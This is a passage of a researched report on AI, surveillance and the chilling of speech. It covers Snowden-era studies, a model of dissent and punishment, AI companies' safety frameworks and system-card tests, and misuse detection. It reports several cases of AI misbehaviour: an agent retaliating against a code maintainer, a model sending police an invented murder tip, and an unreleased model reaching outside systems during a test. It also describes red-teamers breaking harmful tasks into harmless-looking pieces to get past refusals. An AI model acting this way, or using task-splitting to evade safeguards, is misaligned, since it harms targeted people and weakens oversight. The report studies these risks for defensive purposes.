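The domestic-security articles complicate the comparison further. They include pages that few people would be afraid to read, such as "Coast guard" and "Federal Aviation Administration", yet their traffic fell by 19%. Penney calls this drop statistically insignificant, but the paper's table gives it a p-value of 0.010, which researchers usually count as significant. A further calculation, which allowed for the fact that one month's traffic tends to resemble the next's, supports Penney's conclusion. It still showed a 25% drop for the sensitive articles, but no clear drop for the domestic-security articles.

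### The dispute over the Boston bombing

The study became evidence in a lawsuit against the NSA by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. *Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (Penney, 2018) presented the findings to the court on the foundation's behalf. The US Justice Department hired a statistician, Alan Salzberg, at $560 an hour to review them. *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (Salzberg, 2019) rejected both the method and the conclusion.

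Salzberg pointed out that 35 of the 48 articles had their busiest month before May 2013, and only two had it in May. This is weak evidence against a drop in June, because a single news story can give an article its busiest month at any time, and an article that peaked earlier can still lose traffic in June.

His criticism of the equation is stronger. Penney set it to allow for only one break, in June 2013, so if traffic had begun to fall in April, the equation would still have shown a drop in June. Traffic to the 47 articles other than the one on Hamas peaked in April, when two brothers set off homemade bombs at the Boston Marathon. If readers looked up bombs that month and then lost interest, traffic would have declined for reasons unrelated to Snowden.

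Penney (2019), in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, answered that Salzberg had illustrated his case with four articles that worried hardly anyone, those on Pakistan, Iran, Nigeria and Afghanistan. Views of the four most sensitive articles, on improvised explosive devices, dirty bombs, car bombs and ammonium nitrate, all rose until June and then fell. To rebut the bombing theory, Penney also compared versions of the model with the break in March, April, May or June.

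But the articles that people might be most afraid to read are also the ones they would look up after a bombing. The page on ammonium nitrate, which can be used to make explosives, had 138,363 views in April 2013, nearly three times its average for March and May. Penney replaced that figure with the average and still found a drop in June. That adjustment corrects one extreme month for one article, but interest in the whole group could have surged more mildly and faded over the spring.

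A surge in April can't explain everything either. It would barely raise the average for the 17 months before the disclosures, which was well above the average for the 15 months after them. One of Salzberg's objections also looks mistaken. He complained that only half of the monthly totals fell inside the 95% confidence band on Penney's graph, but that kind of band shows how uncertain the trend line is, and individual months often fall outside it.

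Salzberg also looked at traffic from July 2015 to November 2018 and found no long-term decline from the level before the disclosures. His data has a ten-month gap, but the finding still makes a permanent effect unlikely. The evidence suggests that some readers probably avoided sensitive articles for a while, and that the loss was closer to a tenth of the traffic than a third. According to the ACLU's *Wikimedia v. NSA*, the case ended in February 2023, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it.

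### Google searches and a test of speaking

In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2014), Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker looked for the same effect in Google searches. They used Google Trends, a public index of how popular each search term is, to follow 282 terms in eleven countries before and after June 2013. Independent raters had scored each term's sensitivity, including whether it might get someone into trouble with the government or embarrass them in front of a friend.

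Searches for sensitive terms fell by 5%, according to Penney, while another version of the study puts the drop at roughly 10% for terms that might cause trouble with the government. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on a New Zealand statistics blog, called it a "wild exaggeration" to claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words. The post describes a small but definite change in the United States while the total number of searches was still growing.

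The study is more convincing because it separates different kinds of sensitive searches. If Americans had grown wary of Google itself, they would probably have cut back on embarrassing searches too. Priceonomics reports that they did not search less for personally sensitive terms such as "escorts", although people in other countries did. The evidence from abroad is less clear, because StatsChat describes the change as confined to the United States.

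The Wikipedia and Google studies support each other less than two independent studies would. Both took many of their terms from the Homeland Security list and looked for a change in the same month, so a rival explanation such as the Boston bombing could apply to both.

They also measured what people looked up in private, whereas Elizabeth Stoycheff, a communication researcher, asked about people's willingness to speak. In *Under Surveillance* (2016), she reminded some participants, chosen at random, that the government might monitor their activity online. Everyone then saw an invented Facebook post about American air strikes on Islamic State. They answered questions about whether they would be willing to comment on the post or share it, and about what other Americans probably thought.

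Among participants who thought surveillance was justified, the reminder made those who felt outnumbered less willing to speak, which strengthened the spiral of silence. Among those who thought it unjustified, whether they expected others to agree made little difference to their willingness to speak. Random assignment avoids the problem of events like the Boston bombing, but the experiment measured what people said they would do about a made-up post, shortly after a reminder. It can't show how long the effect lasts or how many real posts go unwritten.

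### A model of dissent and punishment

Daymude and colleagues developed a fuller model than the decision rule in the first section. People can soften what they say, and a government or other authority decides how closely to watch and what to punish. The model uses five quantities:

- δ is the person's desired dissent, from 0 for none to 1 for the most extreme.
- β is her boldness, or how much she values acting as she wishes compared with avoiding punishment.
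- τ is the authority's tolerance, the highest level of dissent it will leave unpunished.
- ν is the authority's surveillance, from 0 to 1.
- ψ is the severity of punishment.

She chooses a level of expressed dissent, a, which can be anything from 0 up to δ. The chance that the authority sees it is

ν + (1 − ν) × a

Extreme acts are conspicuous, so the authority is likely to see them even with poor surveillance. Better surveillance therefore makes the most difference to mild dissent. If the level of surveillance (ν) rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the chance of detection rises from 28% to 82% for a mild remark (a = 0.1), but only from 92% to 98% for an extreme act (a = 0.9). If AI lets officials read everything, ordinary people who complain have more to fear from the change than famous dissidents do.

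Her payoff is β × (1 − δ + a) minus the punishment she expects. Suppose first that punishment is uniform, so the authority imposes the same penalty on anything above τ that it sees. Someone whose desired dissent is no higher than τ simply does what she wants, which Daymude and colleagues call compliance. Everyone else has two sensible choices. She can self-censor by going only as far as τ, or she can defy the authority and go all the way to δ. Stopping in between is never better than both, because the penalty is the same however far she goes over the limit, and the benefit and the risk each grow at a steady rate. She defies the authority if

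β × (δ − τ) > ψ × [ν + (1 − ν) × δ]

The left side is what she gains by expressing the extra dissent, and the right side is the severity of the penalty times the chance of detection.

A woman with δ = 0.5 and β = 2 faces an authority with τ = 0.1 and ψ = 1. By speaking freely she gains 2 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.8. With surveillance ν at 0.2, the chance of detection is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so the expected penalty is 0.6, and she speaks. If the authority buys a better system that raises ν to 0.8, the expected penalty becomes 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, which is more than 0.8, so she retreats to 0.1. The law, the penalty and her opinions are the same as before, but she switches because ν has passed 0.6.

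This assumes that she knows about the new system. Daymude and colleagues prove that the same formulas hold if people use their own estimates of the authority's tolerance, surveillance and severity, even when those estimates are wrong. If the authority installs the system secretly, she still believes ν is 0.2, so she keeps speaking and faces a 90% chance of detection instead of 60%. Secret surveillance would therefore get her punished rather than silence her. A false rumour that ν had risen to 0.8 would silence her as effectively as a system she knew about, even if nobody were watching.

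### Uniform and proportional punishment

An authority can also make the penalty grow with the offence. Under this proportional punishment, the penalty is ψ × (a − τ), as when a speeding fine depends on how far a driver exceeded the limit. Saying a little more now raises both the chance of detection and the size of the penalty, so a compromise between silence and defiance can be the best choice. If ν is below 1, the most dissent worth expressing is

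½ × [τ + (β − νψ) / ((1 − ν) × ψ)]

Someone who wants to express less dissent than this expresses as much as she wants, and someone who wants to express more softens her dissent to this level. If the formula gives a result below τ, everyone who would otherwise exceed τ softens their dissent to τ.

The next table applies both rules to four people with the same boldness, β = 2, and an authority with τ = 0.1. Severity is 1 for uniform punishment and 4 for proportional punishment, so a person who goes 0.25 over the limit gets the same penalty under either. Each entry is the dissent the person expresses.

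| Desired dissent | Uniform, ν = 0.2 | Uniform, ν = 0.8 | Proportional, ν = 0.2 | Proportional, ν = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.1 |

Uniform punishment silences moderate critics first, because they have little to gain from crossing the limit and would face the full penalty for it. Extreme critics consider the penalty worth accepting, so the debate is left to loyal citizens and a few extreme critics. When surveillance is weak, proportional punishment lets moderate critics speak freely because their risk is small, while the strongest critics tone down what they say.

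Daymude and colleagues assume that punishment in China and Russia is proportional. Their example of the mild dissent that survives there is the 2021 Chinese meme of "lying flat", which expressed weariness with overwork and mostly stayed in parts of the internet where little was at stake. In the table's last column, better surveillance removes even this kind of dissent.

In the model, an authority can always silence everyone by tolerating no dissent, seeing everything and threatening a severe enough penalty. Nobody then dissents, so it never has to punish anyone. A human-rights group that used the number of arrests to measure repression would therefore detect none.

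Real governments seldom begin with such a policy, so Daymude and colleagues also simulated 100,000 people under an authority that starts with moderate settings. In each round, it slightly changes its tolerance, surveillance or severity, and keeps the change if that reduces the combined burden of dissent and punishment. In one run, the authority first became more tolerant because punishing so many people was burdensome. It then lowered its tolerance step by step, people reduced their dissent in response, and it eventually suppressed almost all dissent. When people were bold enough on average, the authority usually failed to reach suppression and tolerated nearly everything instead. Early resistance matters in the model because it makes punishment burdensome before most people have gone quiet.

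### What the model leaves out

The model assigns the authority a cost for punishing people and for dissent, but none for surveillance. Yet Klein considers the lower cost of surveillance the main thing AI has changed. The model can show what happens when surveillance improves, as in the example, but not how much more surveillance a government would buy once one consultant can do the work of an engineering team. Adding a cost for ν would be the obvious way to study this.

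The authority also never punishes anyone by mistake. Real systems misread jokes, confuse people with the same name and attach political labels to private citizens. The risk of being punished despite staying within the limit could frighten people who would otherwise comply, or it could weaken their reason to hold back.

People in the main model don't influence one another, and their desires and boldness never change. In preliminary work on social influence, Daymude and colleagues had each person drift towards the average of her neighbours. Bold dissenters were rare, so this mostly made them more cautious rather than making others bolder. This work left out the anger that Pan and Siegel found among some Saudis after the government imprisoned well-known critics.

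The model also omits threats to relatives, the kind of leverage the operator in the Uyghur case wanted when looking for people with family in Xinjiang.

The evidence that the model describes real behaviour is limited so far. Daymude and colleagues cite Penney's Wikipedia study as an example of how people react when they learn of more surveillance, but that study has the problems described above. They also cite research on Hong Kong, where Twitter users deleted accounts, removed old posts and moved away from political topics after a new national security law. This research concerns speech instead of reading, but the law lowered tolerance and raised penalties, so the research can't show the effect of surveillance alone.

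### The loss of anonymity

Many critics rely more on a pseudonym than on courage. An authority can read everything an anonymous critic writes and still be unable to punish her because it doesn't know who she is, so the important part of surveillance for her is identification. Researchers reported in 2026 that language models can identify some anonymous users by comparing their writing in different places online.

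The Iranian units that Anthropic describes worked on the same step more directly. One used Claude to build a tool for unmasking users of a messaging service, a tool for finding the identity behind a phone number, and a fake page that tricked people into entering their national ID numbers. In Mali, voice recognition has a similar effect, because it can identify a journalist by her voice even after she buys a new SIM card.

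Losing anonymity can silence people even if they don't think the government is reading more than before. A critic may assume that officials see every post but keep writing because they don't know who she is. If she learns that they can find out, posting immediately seems much riskier to her. Her old posts become dangerous too, and deleting them may not help if someone has already copied them.

She could hide more carefully by using encrypted messages or a virtual private network (VPN), which conceals her online activity from her phone company. But Lakana 360 flags people who use encryption and VPNs, so in Mali these precautions could draw the intelligence service's attention.

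## What AI companies test before releasing a model

The consultant in Mali and the surveillance units in Iran used Claude models that Anthropic had already released. Before releasing a model, AI companies test how much it could help people like them. A capability test measures how well a model can do something dangerous, such as persuade people, often with its safety training reduced so that it doesn't refuse. A refusal test measures how often the model declines to help. The largest companies also publish safety frameworks, which list the capabilities they consider dangerous enough to require stronger safeguards or a delayed release.

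### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

In late 2023 OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which covered persuasion along with cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. Under the framework, each risk was rated from low to critical. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI had said it would not release a model that posed more than a medium risk, so in principle it could have held back a model for being too persuasive.

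The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks, which are now biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI now includes a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI counts a danger as severe if it could cause thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

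In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it would handle persuasion by other means: its Model Spec (a document describing how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

Fortune found experts split over the new framework as a whole, with some praising its clearer categories. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* to dropping persuasion entirely. He also wrote that defending only against dangers one can describe in detail is a doomed approach. He made that point mainly about AI that acts on its own, but it applies to influence too, since nobody can say exactly how a very persuasive model would cause harm.

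Later experiments partly support OpenAI's decision to stop requiring persuasion tests. Most of the effect of AI conversations on political attitudes faded within ten months, so it is hard to call irreversible. But persuasion is unusually easy to measure, and by dropping it OpenAI also gave up the threshold at which it would have held back a model because of its influence on people. The Model Spec and the usage limits don't require anyone to measure how persuasive a model is.

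In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was preparing another version after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a cybersecurity test. The changes it describes are meant to contain models and do not address persuasion.

### Manipulation in the other frameworks

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for "harmful manipulation" to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). It covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts", as quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Version 3.1, from April 2026, still groups manipulation with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s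 Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new version an improvement but notes that it still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

The better-known of Anthropic's two frameworks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but none for manipulation, according to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*. Manipulation appears in the other, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company published in December 2025 to comply with a California law on AI transparency.

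That second framework also covers Anthropic's obligations under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most advanced models must assess four risks: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The code defines harmful manipulation as distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. OpenAI has signed the code too, so it must consider manipulation for European regulators even though its own framework no longer tracks persuasion.

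These definitions fit intimidation poorly. Google DeepMind's wording mentions both beliefs and behaviour, but a journalist who closes her account after a threat has changed only her behaviour. The EU's definition comes closer because it covers behaviour or beliefs, and a threat that names someone's children is personalised. But a campaign that silences 40 local reporters doesn't target a large population, and few people would call the reporters important decision-makers.

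### Claude runs a simulated influence campaign

Anthropic's framework divides manipulation into two tiers. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors. It reaches Tier 2 if it can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and can also build relationships, exploit people's trust and change their beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

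Both tiers depend on how much of the work AI takes over, so they could miss a danger. If AI let each of the 300 Chinese operators harass three times as many dissidents, but the operators still did a third of the work themselves, the model would not reach Tier 2, no matter how many people it helped to silence.

The most detailed published test is in Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026), the document describing the company's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. The researchers gave the model imitation social media platforms, where it could create or acquire accounts, post, and track the results. It had to run a campaign for several simulated weeks while the platforms banned its accounts and limited how often it could post.

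In one scenario, the model had to reduce turnout and enthusiasm for a candidate. In the other, it had to find divisions between demographic groups and inflame them with emotional messages. The researchers ran each scenario eight times at three levels of difficulty and reported the median score out of 32 at the hardest level. They used a "helpful-only" version of the model, which had less of the training that makes it refuse requests.

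Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5 on the first scenario and 28.5 on the second, compared with 24.0 and 23.5 for its predecessor, Mythos 5. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, still needed substantial human direction in the first version of the test, according to the summary *Agentic Influence Campaigns*. The fully trained version of Mythos 5.1 refused both tasks.

These scores are in the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but the company called the result inconclusive. The model scored close to the maximum, so the test could no longer distinguish between models near the threshold. Claude also simulated the people the model tried to influence, and their trust is weak evidence of how much real people would trust it.

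Both reasons are fair, but a threshold is of little use if its test can't show that a model has crossed it, and Anthropic released the model while still working on a better test. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's biology tests, asking what higher number would have triggered the threshold. The card for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, again has a section on influence campaigns.

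The turnout scenario comes closest of these tests to measuring silencing, because a campaign can succeed without changing anyone's favourite candidate. Voting is lawful, so a campaign that frightened people away from the polls would have a chilling effect. But Anthropic describes the task as fake grassroots campaigning against a candidate, which could keep voters at home through disillusionment rather than fear.

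### What Claude refuses to do

The campaign test measures what a model could do for an attacker if it cooperated, while other tests in the card measure whether it cooperates. The table shows Mythos 5.1's results on the tests most relevant to harassment, surveillance and elections. The researchers ran all of these tests without the extra safeguards that monitor the released model, such as software that checks conversations as they happen.

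| Test | What the researchers ask for | What counts as failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests | Help with something harmful, in 16 policy areas and seven languages | The answer helps with the harm | 94.7% harmless |
| Computer tasks | 112 tasks involving surveillance, harmful content or large-scale abuse | The model doesn't refuse | 85.7% refused |
| Coding tasks | 61 requests for malicious software, including tools to monitor people without their consent | The model doesn't refuse | 90.3% refused |
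| Single election requests | 300 requests that break Anthropic's rules | The answer helps with the harm | 99.7% harmless |
| Election conversations | Help with a harmful aim over several messages | An inappropriate response at any point | 90% appropriate |

The figure for computer tasks means that the model did not refuse about 16 of the 112 tasks. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic had released earlier, refused 93.8% of the tasks. The rate of harmless responses to single requests rose to 99.5% on claude.ai, Anthropic's own website, where the company adds safety instructions to every conversation. Developers who use the model in their own products don't have to add those instructions.

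The card has sections on child safety, self-harm, disordered eating and elections, but none on harassment. Some of the requests in the 16 policy areas may well involve harassment, but the results are averaged across all the areas, so they don't show how the model handles it. Most of the gap between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on single requests, for example, came from questions about illegal drugs.

Anthropic also tests the model's own politics by giving it 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing sides, and Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness. The result is useful evidence about the danger that Velez and colleagues studied, a chatbot that slants its answers without telling its users. It does not show whether the model would help someone write a smear.

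OpenAI publishes comparable tests and reports in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that the model responds more safely than its predecessor to difficult requests drawn from real use, including some where the danger comes from context rather than an explicit request. A week after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The warning concerns the model's own misbehaviour, but it applies equally to refusals.

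### Campaigns made of harmless-looking tasks

Most people who want to silence someone don't need to ask a model for that directly. The user in the Chinese police case had ChatGPT edit status reports, and the Iranian units got help with surveillance software after Claude refused to profile people. A test that used only single, openly harmful requests would have missed most of this activity.

Anthropic partly fixed the problem in its September card, which introduced a test with 16 scenarios and 10 conversations for each. Another Claude model plays a user who gradually reveals a deceptive purpose. The scenarios include inventing a network of fake citizens, adapting a government's messages for new audiences, and profiling dissidents and activists. Some requests look like ordinary office work, such as debugging code, sorting posts or editing text. The model being tested fails if it gives even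 partial help towards a harmful result.

In one conversation, Mythos 5.1 helped with the legitimate messages for a social media campaign but declined to write the coordinated posting schedule and invented account histories that would have made the accounts look independent. However, it was worse than Mythos 5 at handling requests about tracking and surveillance over several messages. Reviewers found that it sometimes helped before establishing what a user wanted, and sometimes agreed to things it had already refused. It also accepted claims of authority that it couldn't verify more readily than Opus 5 did, which is a concern for anyone the police want to monitor.

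Even this test is limited, because each user in it reveals the purpose within a single conversation. A real operator can spread the tasks over many conversations, or over several companies' models as MJ Rathbun's operator did, and never reveal the purpose.

Outside testers tried splitting up a task in this way for the card's cybersecurity section. They asked Fable 5.1 for pieces such as small, self-contained programs, without showing it the target or the overall aim. Six of their ten sessions produced no working attack. The other four each produced one only after a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps.

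The same approach would probably work better for harassment than for cyberattacks. The last step of a cyberattack is technically difficult, but almost anyone can combine a person's work history, a map of her neighbourhood and a politely worded letter into a threat. Without extra instructions, Mythos 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests in Anthropic's test set. That is good for ordinary users, but it suggests an attacker who can make every task look harmless will rarely be refused.

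### Measuring how much a model helps an attacker

A company could test how much a new model helps attackers silence people without exposing anyone to abuse. Researchers would invent a set of journalists, with websites, colleagues and relatives, and ask volunteers to plan a campaign against one of them on an imitation platform like Anthropic's. Some volunteers would use the new model, and others would use only a search engine and an older model that anyone can download. The difference between the groups would show what the new model adds to the tools attackers already have.

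The most useful test result would be the time it takes to produce one convincing attack. In an invented example, an operator who works 40 hours a week and spends four hours tailoring each attack by hand can attack 10 people a week. If the model cuts that time to 30 minutes, the operator can attack 80. If 1,000 people speak publicly on the subject, each person's weekly chance of being attacked rises from 1% to 8%.

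Under the rule from the first section, that increase would silence people who have little to gain from speaking, if they know about the higher risk and platforms don't block the extra messages. Researchers could run all the messages through a real platform's filters to see how many get past them.

Researchers should not use simulated journalists to measure the silence itself, because language models are poor stand-ins for real people's reactions.

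A company could also test whether an agent attacks people without being told to. Researchers could give it a blog, have a simulated maintainer reject its code, and count how often it publishes something hostile about the maintainer. They could repeat this with instructions like those in Rathbun's file, such as never to stand down. If an agent retaliated in one run out of 1,000, a company would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. Shambaugh discovered this problem when an agent targeted him, but a simulation would let a company look for it without involving a real person.

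### Measuring whether people stop posting

Measuring silence itself requires human participants, and Google DeepMind (2026) has already built most of what such an experiment would need. In its manipulation research, researchers ask participants about their attitudes, then randomly assign them to a group without AI or to one of two groups in which an AI steers them, more explicitly in one than in the other. They then measure attitudes again, observe what participants do, and explain the experiment to them.

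Researchers could adapt this to silencing by having volunteers post their views on a private forum, showing them either neutral or hostile replies, and then inviting them to post again. Asking for their opinions in private at the start and end would help separate a chilling effect from persuasion.

| Private opinion afterwards | Later posts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The same | The same | Little or no effect |
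| The same | Fewer or softer | A chilling effect, or simply annoyance |
| Different | In line with the new opinion | Persuasion |
| The same but less confident | Fewer or softer | Doubt, fear or both |

Asking people why they posted less would help with the ambiguous cases. Researchers could also compare hostile replies written by people with those written by the model, and replies that mention something personal with replies that don't. The second comparison would test Jonathon Penney's claim that threats silence people more when they fit the individual.

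The experiment wouldn't need the tens of thousands of people that persuasion researchers have recruited. Research on the spiral of silence implies a difference of 10 percentage points, for example 55% of people posting again after neutral replies and 45% after hostile ones. With about 390 people in each group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A difference half that size would take about 1,570 in each group.

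### How far researchers could ethically go

The main obstacle is that researchers can only use mild hostility, such as rude or contemptuous replies. Participants would need to know beforehand that they might see unpleasant messages and be able to leave at any time without losing their payment. Researchers would also have to turn away people who are already being stalked or threatened, even though those people are the most likely to be silenced.

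Asking for participants' consent also weakens the test. Someone who knows the hostility is part of an experiment has no reason to fear that a stranger will turn up at her door. Researchers could hide which replies are real until the end, but most participants would still assume that a university or company wouldn't let anyone hurt them. A small effect would therefore be weak evidence about how serious threats affect people. A large effect would be alarming, although it might fade within days.

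A browser extension like the one Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used could get around part of this problem. Journalists who already receive a lot of abuse could volunteer for a filter that hides it, and a randomly chosen half would get the filter two months before the rest. If the first group posted more during those months, abuse had probably been holding them back. Nobody would see more abuse than usual, but someone would have to read the hidden messages and pass on any credible threats. The experiment would show how much less journalists post because of a given amount of abuse, which the tests on the attacker's side can't measure, but it wouldn't test a particular model before its release.

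A company would also have to be careful with the results, because the police units described earlier could use a list of the messages that best silence people, or records of what participants in an authoritarian country were afraid to say.

### Whether silencing is severe enough

OpenAI's criteria suggest why companies might leave silencing to their usage policies, the rules that users must follow. Silencing is plausible, and researchers could measure at least some of it. But it rarely kills many people, and it is hardly new, since Chinese police were frightening critics by telephone long before they had language models. Most people who stop posting can also start again, though a closed newspaper may never reopen.

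Anthropic made a similar distinction in its June 2026 proposals for legislation. It recommended that new obligations for the largest developers cover harms that are severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near future, but accepted that the list of risks might have to change (Anthropic, 2026).

There is also a practical argument for a high threshold. When a model crosses a threshold, the company may have to delay its release or build expensive safeguards. Almost any language model can write a frightening letter, including free downloadable ones, so a threshold at that level would apply to every new model while protecting almost nobody.

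The argument is weaker for silencing on a national scale. Lakana 360 monitors a whole country's mobile networks, and in Daymude and colleagues' simulation, small steps could add up to almost complete suppression. A severity test designed to detect a single disaster would miss harm that builds up gradually. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the EU also include manipulation without requiring thousands of deaths. If a fake campaign to reduce turnout is serious enough for Anthropic's framework, a campaign that frightens a country's journalists into silence should be too.

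A company can test for a harm even if it sets no threshold for it. Anthropic publishes refusal rates for requests about elections and eating disorders, though neither subject has its own catastrophic threshold. It could also publish refusal rates for harassment requests, and report how many hours a new model saves an attacker, without promising to delay a release over the result.

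## How AI companies detect misuse and judge its impact

Tests before release can't show how people will use a model, so AI companies also look for misuse among their users. When they find an organised campaign, they ban its accounts and sometimes publish a threat report, which describes what the operators did and how far their material spread.

An AI company can notice an operation earlier than a social media platform can, because it may see the operators choosing targets and drafting posts before they circulate. Anthropic says this often lets it disrupt an operation before it gets going. But the company can't see the material once the operators take it elsewhere, so it then has to rely on public sources and data from other companies.

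### How investigators find an operation

Some cases begin with a classifier, software trained to flag suspicious activity, and others begin with a tip. Anthropic found a Russian operation in the Central African Republic after hearing from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. It found a Kenyan operation after OpenAI warned it about people who had returned to ChatGPT after an earlier ban. OpenAI's investigation of a Cambodian fraud ring, described in *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), started with a lead from WhatsApp.

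AI companies can seldom identify misuse from a single request. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), much of the activity the company investigates falls into a "gray zone" of tasks, such as translating a text or building a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on context. Investigators therefore look for patterns across many requests and accounts. One operator in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts and a script that always asked for 15 headlines, 3 invented news stories and 15 descriptions of images. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites that looked independent, but the sites shared one technical identifier, and some published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other.

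Operators also give themselves away. Iranian propagandists used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide their location from Anthropic, but named their employers in conversation with Claude.

After a ban, the company can share indicators such as web domains, internet addresses and account names so other companies can find the rest of the network. Investigators can also use AI to help with the search. At an event hosted by OpenAI, its investigators Ben Nimmo and Albert Zhang described using AI agents to spot suspicious patterns and support research in public sources.

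### Monitoring can silence users too

To detect misuse and judge its impact, a company has to examine conversations that its users may have thought were private. People who know this may stop asking about sensitive subjects, especially if they think the company could report them to the police. A system meant to protect critics from surveillance could then have its own chilling effect.

Most of the people a misuse classifier flags may be innocent, because few users work for influence operations. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 of a chatbot's 100 million users do. A classifier that catches 90% of these operators and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other users would flag 900 operators and about 100,000 innocent people. Reviewers would have to check more than 100 innocent accounts for every guilty one.

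Those mistakes would probably do the most harm to people who already have reason to be afraid. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so an Iranian dissident who wants to use Claude needs a VPN and perhaps a foreign phone number, as the propagandists did. A journalist investigating police surveillance may ask many of the same technical questions as someone building a surveillance system.

Nervous users have to guess at much of what the companies' published policies mean for them. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities "where appropriate", and OpenAI said it had given information about both of its October 2026 cases to the relevant authorities. In August 2025 OpenAI said it might refer users to the police if its reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. That threshold is much clearer, and few critics of a government would come near it, but users still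 have to trust the reviewers to tell a threat from a joke or a short story.

AI can also create false suspicions. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) links to the outlet's coverage of a Claude model that, during a test, sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The police complained that Anthropic took two months to detect and report the mistake. The incident is a good reason to have a person check any referral, although the tip did not come from Anthropic's monitoring of its users.

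Visits to sensitive Wikipedia articles and Google searches on sensitive topics both fell slightly after the Snowden disclosures. This is the closest evidence in the earlier sections on how much people might hold back when AI companies monitor their chats. The effect could be larger for chatbots, because people often tell them far more about themselves than they would type into a search box. But a company that reads chats to find fraudsters may frighten people less than an intelligence agency does.

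AI companies could measure chilling effects themselves. Threat reports are public reminders that staff can read what users write, so a company could count conversations on lawful but sensitive subjects, such as protest rights, before and after publishing a report. It could then compare the change with any change in conversations about cooking or homework. Software could count the conversations without anyone reading them. But only the company has the data, and it would have little incentive to publish an embarrassing result.

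The objection is a good argument for keeping monitoring narrow but a weak one for abandoning it, because Uyghur journalists and Iranian exiles also lose their freedom to speak when someone uses a model against them. Nimmo and Zhang say they look for deception and hidden coordination and do not try to suppress legitimate debate. That standard protects people who merely hold unpopular opinions, but it fits open intimidation less well, since a police officer who threatens a critic in his own name deceives nobody. Companies could also keep reviewers away from accounts that show only one weak sign of misuse, and publish how many users they reviewed, wrongly banned and referred to the police.

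### The Breakout Scale

After finding an operation, both companies rate its impact on a scale that Nimmo devised before he joined OpenAI. His paper *The Breakout Scale* divides influence operations into six categories by how far their material travels. The table applies these categories to an invented rumour that a mayor takes bribes.

| Category | How far the material spreads | The rumour about the mayor |
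|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | It stays in one local Facebook group |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform | Members of the group repeat it on Telegram |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Football fans and business owners share it on Facebook, Telegram and X |
| 4 | Mainstream media outside social media | A newspaper reports it |
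| 5 | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people | A famous singer repeats it |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or any call for violence | The city suspends the mayor |

Investigators seldom know what an operation is meant to achieve, and they can't easily tell whether it changed anyone's mind. Nimmo based the scale on things they can observe as soon as the material appears, so that researchers can check each other's ratings. Brookings, the think tank that published it, describes this as a way to assess impact "without having to measure changes in behavior of those targeted". This helps when an investigator has only a few days and a list of links. But to assess chilling effects, an investigator needs to know whether the targets changed their behaviour.

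### A fake newsroom and a false front

Anthropic put the French agency's network in Category 2. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and more than 250 fake commenting accounts helped promote them, but few real people responded. The scale ranks one article that a newspaper picks up above thousands that hardly anyone reads. That ranking makes sense if the aim was to change public opinion.

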